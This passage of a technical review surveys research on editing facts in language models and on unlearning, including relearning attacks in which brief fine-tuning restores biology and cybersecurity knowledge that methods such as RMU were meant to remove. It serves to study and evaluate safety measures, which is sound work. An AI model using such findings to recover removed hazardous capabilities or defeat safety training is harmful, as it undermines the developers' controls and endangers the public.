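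The projection still helps a great deal. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues found that 98.9% of the edits had succeeded with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On neighbouring facts that should not have changed, the original model scored 89.5%, the AlphaEdit model 67.9% and the MEMIT model 51.6%. AlphaEdit thus did less damage to neighbouring facts than MEMIT, but still more than half as much.

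### The hypothesis that edits spread along fragile directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose another way a local edit could cause general damage. A layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren and colleagues ran 100,000 texts through several models and, for each direction $k$, calculated a singular value $\sigma_k$ that measures how much the activations vary along it. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 75 million times the smallest. They call this unevenness dimensional collapse.

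They then compare the change an edit makes along a direction, $c_k$, with the usual size of the activations there, which is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ texts:

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

If an edit shifts activations by 0.01 along a direction where they typically vary by 1, $R_k$ is 0.01 and the change is negligible. Where they typically vary by 0.0001, the same shift gives an $R_k$ of 100. On this hypothesis, even a small edit greatly distorts the directions with little natural variation, later layers carry the distortion forward, and reasoning unrelated to the edited fact eventually fails. If successive edits shift activations in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

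The derivation assumes that each edit is small and that the main directions of variation stay fixed. The second assumption soon fails under ROME. Ren and colleagues measured how closely the ten strongest directions in layer 30 of the Llama model aligned with the original ones, where 1 is perfect alignment. The score was 0.97 after 10 ROME edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.005 after 100. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, it was 0.996. They conclude that real damage can be worse than their formula predicts.

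Their experiments made edits one after another and had the model write out its answers, which another language model then marked. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of edited facts that the model answered correctly changed as follows:

| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
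| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger models did not escape. On Qwen3-14B, ROME's success rate fell from 68% for single edits to almost zero over the full dataset.

To test how editing affects reasoning, Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to work through problems in writing, and gave it five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and 0% after 100. On three broader tests of science, general knowledge and reasoning, the average fell from 54.2% to 49.1% after 10 edits and to 0% after 100. With AlphaEdit, the scores after 100 edits were 53.1% and 52.9%, close to the originals. Edits to this model also tended to fail in a way that short answers would not reveal. The model produced the right next token, but then returned to the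 old fact as it reasoned and rejected the new one.

These results establish that a series of local edits can destroy a model's reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that fragile directions are the cause. Across different numbers of edits, a higher $R_k$ went with fewer successful edits for ROME and MEMIT, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. But distortion and damage both increase as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few measurements.

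The measurements after a single edit are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In layer 5 of the Llama model, $R_k$ was above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions, but the model still worked. The average $R_k$ was 339, but one direction, with a value of about 1.4 million, accounts for nearly all of that. The average was the same for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, although after 50 edits this model answered only 2% of the edited facts correctly with ROME and 83% with AlphaEdit. In layers 10 to 30, the average size of the change in activations agreed to two decimal places across the three methods. Since the methods compute different edits, the measurements may reflect something other than the edit.

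Overlap between keys explains the contrast between ROME and AlphaEdit more directly, because AlphaEdit's projection is designed to remove that overlap. It is also consistent with the damage AlphaEdit still caused. On a second dataset, AlphaEdit's edits reduced the Llama model's score on questions they should not have affected from 30.2% to 1.3%. AlphaEdit also penalizes large changes, which may explain part of its advantage over ROME, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis and accept that editing may still work under careful constraints.

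### What the entanglement explanation predicts

The first prediction is that damage rises with overlap. If two edits are the same size, the one whose key resembles many other inputs should do more harm than the one whose key is distinct. The best test is to vary the overlap while keeping everything else fixed, and a few experiments have tried this.

Damage should also rise with the number of edits, though test scores may not fall steadily. A ReLU can completely remove a small amount of interference, and the model keeps giving a correct answer until the accumulated shift is large enough for another answer to outrank it. This may be why MEMIT appeared stable for 500 edits and had failed completely by 1,000. A repair that passes its tests may therefore have left other answers closer to failing.

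The way an edit fails can help distinguish the two explanations. ROME's formula always produces the requested output at the edited key. If entanglement is the obstacle, a change meant to add an ability should improve performance on the target inputs but cause harm elsewhere. If training has already captured the available gains, the change should improve performance little even on the target inputs, whether or not it causes harm elsewhere.

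The formula gives the same side effect at $k'$ whether $v^*$ corrects a library's opening hours or supplies a step in a proof. Since the purpose of the edit makes no difference, entanglement should affect repairs and capability gains alike. Entanglement can explain why repairs do better only with an extra premise.

One possible explanation is that repairs affect fewer keys than new skills do. A fact about the Space Needle is tied to one subject, while long division has to work on countless inputs, so adding that skill would resemble making hundreds of edits at once. This can be tested, since correcting 300 unrelated facts should then do about as much harm as adding a skill that needs 300 keys. Broad repairs should also be as risky as new skills, but the edit that stopped a model from looping affected its behaviour on many different problems and still raised its score several-fold. The explanation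 fits that result only if looping depends on a separate direction that overlaps little with those used for mathematics.

Another possible explanation is that the tests for repairs are easier. A few prompts on unrelated subjects will miss most of the keys that an edit has shifted, so repairs may do as much hidden damage as failed attempts to improve capabilities.

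## Experiments that edit facts

Factual edits almost always work on the field's usual tests. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, reran ROME on CounterFact, a standard set of facts each paired with a false replacement. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They applied each edit separately to the original model.

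| Test | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the old one | 100% | 100% |
| The same, on rewordings | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Original answer still preferred for related subjects | 75.6% | 79.0% |

MEMIT does about as well. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested it on a set of facts that Llama 3 8B already knew. It succeeded on 100% of edited prompts and 94.1% of rewordings, and preserved 86.1% of answers about related subjects.

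These scores compare only two answers. If an edited model gives "English" a probability of 5%, "French" 1% and an irrelevant word 60%, the edit counts as a success. CounterFact also replaces truths with falsehoods, whereas developers usually want to replace falsehoods with truths. Much of what a model learned in training contradicts a false replacement, so these edits may be harder to make consistent than real corrections.

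### Editing away from where a fact seems to be stored

Meng and colleagues chose which layer ROME would edit by finding where, on average, restoring an activation brought back the right answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this method, called causal tracing, predicts where an edit will work for each fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, already completed correctly.

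For each fact and layer, the study compared the tracing effect with the rewrite score. Adding noise to obscure the subject's name lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the tracing effect is the share of that loss recovered by restoring activations around the layer. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the Space Needle's city, and 0.001 after noise has obscured the name. If restoring the activations raises it to 0.46, the tracing effect is about one half. The rewrite score is how much ROME raises the new answer's probability by editing the layer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

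If ROME worked by overwriting a stored fact, it should do best at layers with a large tracing effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

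The figure for layer choice is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from poor results at the last layer. Scores near the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing results and edit success with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They then designed an edit to resemble tracing as closely as possible, adding noise to the subject and using the correct answer as the target. Tracing predicted success somewhat better for this edit, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

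ROME can evidently change an answer without editing the place where the fact seems to be stored, which is a problem for the idea of a local repair. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions. The old association may then remain in the model, and a different prompt could strengthen it enough to bring back the old answer.

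A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour was stored in the edited weights. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch tried to make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by changing the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads because a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones using those heads' activations. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model more truthful, but doing the same at randomly chosen heads had little effect.

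Despite that result, the 16 heads may not be special. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best rank-one edit for each set of heads, random sets worked as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched training across all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each did as well as training across all the heads, and the classifier had not been especially accurate on any of the five.

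Truthfulness is a much broader target than one fact, and Alpaca probably already had most of the relevant knowledge. Interventions at many places in the model might push it to use that knowledge. This makes repairs easier for developers to find, but success at one location does not show that the behaviour was separate from the rest of the model.

### Making many edits

Single edits rarely cause visible harm to a model's general abilities, but repeated edits can. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited models repeatedly and tested them on general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. With most methods, Llama 2 7B began to lose these abilities before about 20 edits. KN, which changes individual neurons thought to hold a fact, damaged the model before the tenth edit, while PMET, a method related to MEMIT, preserved its abilities for hundreds of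 edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

Li and colleagues also compared six models from one family, with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The larger ones deteriorated more slowly under ROME, which fits the entanglement explanation if larger models have more room to keep their keys apart. However, the damage from MEMIT had no clear relation to size. Even a few dozen edits weakened some models' safety behaviour, though none of the edits had targeted it.

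Newer procedures handle thousands of edits. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of nine methods, in batches of 100. Depending on the method, 95.6% to 98.4% of the CounterFact edits made the model produce the exact new answer. MEMIT reached 98.2%, although Fang and colleagues had found a 65.7% success rate for it after the same number of edits to the same model. MEMIT probably did better in the newer experiment because earlier edits were added to the knowledge that MEMIT is designed to preserve, a step borrowed from AlphaEdit. Much of AlphaEdit's original advantage in edit success may therefore have come from protecting earlier edits rather than from its projection.

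A high success rate doesn't show how the edits affected the rest of the model. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) corrected 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with three recent methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that computes the edits. UltraEdit needs no second network, and its developers have used it for as many as a million edits. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on general tests fell steadily as the edits accumulated.

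Gu and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities of the model's original answers to unrelated questions had moved. With AlphaEdit, the average shift was 6.32 on a logarithmic scale, which means a probability rose or fell by a factor of more than 500. But the share of unrelated questions that the model answered correctly, as judged by another language model, fell only from 44.4% to 42.1%. Shared weights would produce this pattern, shifting the probabilities of many answers while changing few of the answers themselves.

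UltraEdit moved unrelated answers by 2.46 on the same scale, about 12 times less. But it also changed the intended answers less, raising the new answer's advantage over the old one to 2.95, compared with 14.40 for AlphaEdit. Weaker edits can be part of why a method looks safe.

### Whether the new answer replaces the old one

Gu and colleagues scored the same 1,000 corrections in several ways. Researchers often score an answer by teacher forcing, in which they supply the correct earlier tokens and check only whether the model gets the next one. To test whether a model names John Russell Hind as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, they might supply "John Russell" and check for "Hind". In a stricter test, the model writes the whole answer unaided. Gu and colleagues added a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses between its original answer and the corrected one.

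| Share of corrected answers (%) | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Exact answer written unaided | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Written answer accepted by another model | 34.0 | 84.4 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Chosen over the original answer | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

They call the gap between writing the new answer and choosing it surface compliance. It is large for RLEdit and UltraEdit, whose edited models chose the correction hardly more often than the unedited model did. In another comparison in the same paper, these edited models chose it less often than the unedited model. AlphaEdit did much better, so the gap is not inevitable. The gap may arise because all three methods target the words of the answer, while a multiple-choice question requires a letter. The model has to use the new fact to pick the letter,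 and an edit that only makes certain words more likely would not help much with that.

Gu and colleagues then added a short passage supporting the old answer to the prompt. The AlphaEdit model now chose the correction only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. The drop alone does not prove that the old fact survived, because a passage in the prompt should influence a model. But the edited model scored below the unedited one, which suggests that the edit had made its answer easier to sway.

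Negation exposes a different weakness. After an edit that changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English, "English" is the wrong way to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports how often Llama 3 8B produced it anyway:

| Dataset | Method | New answer after "is" (%) | New answer after "is not" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 |
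| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 87.5 |
| WikiCounterfact | AlphaEdit | 65.4 | 4.2 |

The experimenters also made the edits with negated statements. After AlphaEdit edited the model with CounterFact sentences of the form "is not English", the model still completed the positive sentence with "English" in 83.0% of cases.

ROME's formula makes this unsurprising. The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Darrieux". A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at that token cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edited layer therefore makes the same change in both cases, and only later processing can separate them. On WikiCounterfact it usually did, and the new answer followed "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases across the nine methods. The main comparison doesn't include an unedited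 model, so some of the failures on the other datasets may come from the model's general difficulty with negation.

When the experimenters asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the new CounterFact statements were true, MEMIT's success rate fell from 93.4% to 37.3% and AlphaEdit's from 86.0% to 31.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so scores this low suggest that the model was often still judging by the old fact, although a general tendency to answer "false" would have the same effect.

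Xie and colleagues tried to bring the old answer back directly by putting an introduction before the prompt. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but the old one after such an introduction. They used three introductions: an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on every ordinary prompt, but the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after the summary, 68.2% after the repetition and 34.5% after the question. For MEMIT, the corresponding rates were 52.8%, 40.2% and 37.2%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B was no more resistant, and MEMIT's edits to it failed in 66% to 79% of cases.

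Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which an introduction had already caused ROME, MEMIT or MEND to fail, so these rates measure how often the other methods failed on facts known to be vulnerable, not how often edits fail in general. The result still shows that a method can score perfectly on the usual test and fail often on such facts.

They then looked inside the models. The introduction alters the key because it comes before the subject's name. As expected, the new answer was weaker at the subject's last token in the early layers. The old answer entered mainly through a few attention heads in late layers. Switching off those heads in a Llama model edited with ROME lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%.

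ROME edits a feed-forward layer, not those heads. The heads may store the old fact, in which case the edit missed part of what it was meant to replace, as the results of Hase and colleagues would suggest. Or they may be copying the old answer from the introduction, which contains it. A test in which the introduction named a third, unrelated answer would help separate the two possibilities. Most of the old answer's probability remained when the heads were switched off, so they are at most part of the reason it persists.

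### Reversing an edit

The surest way to undo a wrong correction is to restore a saved copy of the weights, but that also removes every later edit. Caddeo and colleagues instead made a second edit that swapped the original and new answers. After they used ROME to change a fact in GPT-2 XL and then change it back, the model again preferred the original answer in 99.9% of cases, and in 96.1% when the prompt was reworded. The share of correct preferences for related subjects rose from 75.6% to 78.4%.

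Restoring the true answer with ROME is weaker evidence that the old knowledge survived than it may seem. ROME can install a false answer in 100% of cases, so it could install the true one even if no trace of the original remained. The result does show that a model usually still works normally after one edit followed by its opposite.

Caddeo and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The median edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity by less than 0.01%. But in 0.4% of cases it rose above 1,000, which means that the model had collapsed, and in the worst case it reached about 80,000 times its original value. The worst reversal on GPT-J multiplied it by more than a million. They saw no collapses with MEMIT. A developer who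 relies on averages could easily miss a failure this rare, but measuring perplexity after each edit would catch it.

Repeated changes are harder to undo. Gu and colleagues corrected 1,000 facts, replaced the corrections with false answers, and then reapplied the corrections. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correction 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, the rate fell from 41.9% to 27.8%, below the unedited model's 33.7%. The first and third rounds had the same targets, so the difference comes from what the intervening edits left in the weights. This agrees with the formula for accumulated error, since an opposite edit cancels an earlier one only if the two match exactly.

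### How changes spread to related facts

Some other answers ought to change with an edited fact. If a developer makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should no longer say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital, but its answers about French rivers should stay the same. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, describe editing and unlearning as a single problem, in which the developer looks for new weights $\theta'$ that minimise

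$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta') + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pres}}(\theta') + \lambda_2 R(\theta', \theta)$$

The first term measures how far the answers that should change are from their targets. The second measures how far the answers that should stay the same have moved, and the third penalises the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. In editing, the target is a new fact, and in unlearning it is a neutral response that no longer favours the old answer. Neither of the first two terms directly covers prompts the developer did not think to include, so the model's answers to those prompts depend on how it generalises.

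Luo and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They generated multiple-choice questions in biology, economics, history and physics at three levels of generality. For the DNA double helix, the three levels covered what it is, how it changed molecular biology, and the year it was discovered.

Editing tended to spread too far and change related answers that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to spread far enough. Luo and colleagues also sorted the failures they saw when the models answered open-ended questions:

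| Failure | Editing (%) | Unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Related knowledge changed unintentionally | 35 | 15 |
| Old knowledge remained | 20 | 35 |
| New and related knowledge contradicted each other | 30 | 12 |
| Performance on unrelated tasks fell | 18 | 10 |

Both problems could occur around the same fact. As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell. Models kept giving the old answer to questions that reversed the edited relation. For example, after an edit changing which country Paris is the capital of, a model still gave the old answer when asked for a country's capital. It could therefore say that Paris is the capital of Germany in one context and of France in another. Specific facts were easier to change than broad concepts, which have more consequences.

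Unlearning preserved more of the model's other knowledge but was less effective at changing the targeted answers. Accuracy on the questions it was supposed to change never rose above about 30%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Editing reached 50% to 60% in economics. Luo and colleagues also trained ReLearn towards the updated fact, whereas unlearning normally aims at a neutral response. The difference may therefore have more to do with these two methods than with editing and unlearning in general.

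The entanglement explanation accounts well for changes that spread too far, because related subjects are likely to have similar keys. It accounts for surviving knowledge only if the fact also depends on weights that the edit did not change. The optimisation explanation is consistent with edits succeeding, but it accounts for little of either failure.

In these experiments, "success" usually means that the new answer appears in the contexts the tester checked. The old answer may return in other contexts, and conclusions that depended on it may never change. This kind of success could be enough for a library's opening hours, because users mostly ask for them directly.

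## Experiments that test whether unlearned knowledge is gone

An old answer that occasionally returns matters far more when a developer has tried to remove knowledge of how to make a pathogen, because some users may try to recover that knowledge. Unlearning can reduce a model's score on dangerous questions to the level of guessing, but in most experiments a little further training restores much of the lost accuracy.

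### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training, minimises the average log-probability of the texts $x$ in the forget set $F$:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) proposed gradient ascent as a way to make models forget private text, and reported little or no loss of general language ability in larger models. But gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the text, which has no lower limit, so training can keep changing the weights long after the text has become improbable. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), gradient ascent brought scores on questions about biological and cyber weapons close to chance, but also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

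Developers have two common ways to limit the damage. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, replaces the forget loss with one that levels off:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, a text whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value contributes about 2% of the gradient it would under gradient ascent.

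All these forget losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to the forget texts. A weight change that leaves the knowledge in the model but keeps it from affecting the output therefore lowers the losses just as well as one that erases the knowledge.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on a layer inside the model instead. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the layer's activation vector at token $t$, RMU minimises

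$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $R$ is the retain set. The first term moves the activations for every forget-set token towards the same meaningless vector. The second keeps the retain-set activations where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the effect on the forget set as a collapse to a single point, which leaves later layers with little to tell one token from another.

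RMU came from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The paper's first version describes a forerunner of RMU called CUT. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where random guessing gives 25%. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on the most closely related subjects, virology and computer security, dropped sharply. CUT changed only three neighbouring layers, so whatever the other layers stored remained unchanged.

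CUT's developers at first thought that it did more than hide information, because simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance. But scrambled activations can defeat such a classifier even if the weights still hold the knowledge. Their paper also acknowledges that CUT does not prevent relearning in models with public weights.

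### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. If the knowledge is gone, restoring it should take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets this as the gold standard for removal. A fast return suggests that the weights still held most of the information and that the training only restored access to it. However, the result is hard to interpret if the test trains on the removed facts, because that training may simply teach them again.

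*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that avoids this problem, based on a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights whether the true year was 1948 or 1949. Formally, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the true answer, $U(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another.

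To test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, researchers collected facts that don't help in guessing one another and split them into two groups. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on the first and tested it on the second. Choosing the right one of four answers requires 2 bits of information, so 157 independent questions require 314 bits, and the retraining examples supply none of them. If the model answers well, the information must have survived in its weights.

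Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts from its pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They tried to unlearn these facts with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and set each method's strength so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For every method, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

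This ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which still recovers about 80% of the original model's margin over guessing.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates. If the dates were hard to remove only because they shared weights with other knowledge, sacrificing that knowledge should have made it possible to remove them.

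The researchers also checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. This guaranteed that the facts remained in the weights. Unlearning cut accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and retraining the model on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

When a model learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, however, gradient difference and training on wrong answers left a recovery ratio below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything, but RMU did not. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining. The test also requires independent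 facts, so it is unsuitable for a skill such as programming.

### Why removed knowledge returns quickly

One possible reason is that training can switch off part of a network without erasing it. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, a)$ and the layer multiplies that output by a column of weights $w$. If unlearning lowers $a$ from 2 to −1 on the forget set, the neuron outputs zero there. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to the neuron's output, so it is also zero. The gradient for the incoming weights is zero too, because a small change in $a$ leaves the output at zero. Further unlearning on those texts therefore leaves $w$ unchanged.

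Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, propose this as the reason unlearning is so easy to reverse. They conclude that backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, tends to disable abilities rather than remove them. The old contents of $w$ become usable again if a change in an earlier layer raises $a$ above zero. Until then, the same blockage should hinder relearning, since retraining also uses gradients. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows a similar effect in a small network with overlapping features. After training had suppressed one output, changing only that output's bias, a constant added to it, could make the network recognise the feature again.

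Sondej and colleagues' method, MUDMAN, trains a copy of the model on the forget set to reactivate its dormant parts. It computes the unlearning gradient on the copy and applies it to the main model, skipping about half of the weights because changing them would raise the loss on the retain set. This follows the premise of the optimisation explanation that pretraining has left the weights near their best values, so unnecessary changes do harm.

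In tests on Python programming and biology, with models of 14 million to 1 billion weights, MUDMAN beat an earlier method, TAR, by 40%. Skipping the harmful changes accounted for most of the improvement. Using the copy helped in most experiments, but it did nothing when the target was a tendency towards cruelty, so support for the dormancy hypothesis is only moderate.

Sondej and colleagues also tried to delete abilities without gradient steps. Removing the individual weights that mattered most for the forget set worked much better than removing whole neurons, as one would expect if each neuron serves several functions. Neither method worked as well as ordinary gradient steps.

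Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause in the directions that unlearning changes. They ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and found that a few dominant directions held most of the variation in its activations. Gradient ascent mainly changed those directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. It reversed much less along the minor ones. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that $T$ steps of retraining undo along direction $k$ is about

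$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If retraining has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions. Some runs also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. They evaluated the results with Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

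| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned → retrained (%) | Biology, unlearned → retrained (%) | MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 |

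MCU alone made little difference, and most of the effect came from CIR. Both methods avoid the dominant directions, so the results still favour that approach. When Xiao and colleagues instead removed the same number of middling or random directions, the cybersecurity score after retraining was about 37%, compared with 31.6% for MCU.

The runs with CIR also kept MMLU close to its original level, which suggests that the dominant directions serve many functions. MCU alone did not protect MMLU, which was slightly lower with it than without it. The CIR runs are some evidence against Ren and colleagues' hypothesis that changes along directions with little natural variation wreck a model. The comparison is loose, though, because CIR filters the gradient and does not directly control how the activations change.

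Relearning also depends on how the training examples are worded. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of these authors, then tested whether harmless training would bring back those authors' full names. One training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for the full names of different authors.

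The second set shared more of its wording with the removed questions. Its average similarity to them was 0.4513, compared with 0.2349 for the first set, on a scale where 1 means identical text. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the names, even though its questions contained them. Training on the second set restored names after a few steps.

The reason seems to be that unlearning suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the name that follows it. Once training on similar sentences made the phrase probable again, the name returned too. Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which reduced the similarity to 0.2241. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded set, the names no longer returned. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with its average score on the retained authors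 rising from 0.16 to 0.31.

The two training sets differ in more than wording, since only one includes requests for names. The model also learned TOFU's facts through fine-tuning. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can lower its loss on a uniform forget set by suppressing a sentence pattern, a fault that developers can fix.

### A sweep of methods on open models

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether existing methods could remove an ability from a model, keep it removed after retraining, and preserve related skills. None of the methods did all three. The targets were harmless, mainly geography, invented facts about film directors, and programming in Perl. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion weights.

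Many models could still recognise facts that they no longer stated. Two versions of Qwen3-8B, trained to refuse, declined all 159 geography questions. When they judged a weaker model's candidate answers, they picked the true one 90.8% of the time when it was listed, compared with 96.2% for the unmodified model. An attacker would have gained little from this, because the weaker model's most common suggestion was already right for 85.2% of the facts. The RMU results are clearer. The deepest edits, in layer 27, cut accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%, but yes-or-no questions still identified every true answer. All 24 RMU settings also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

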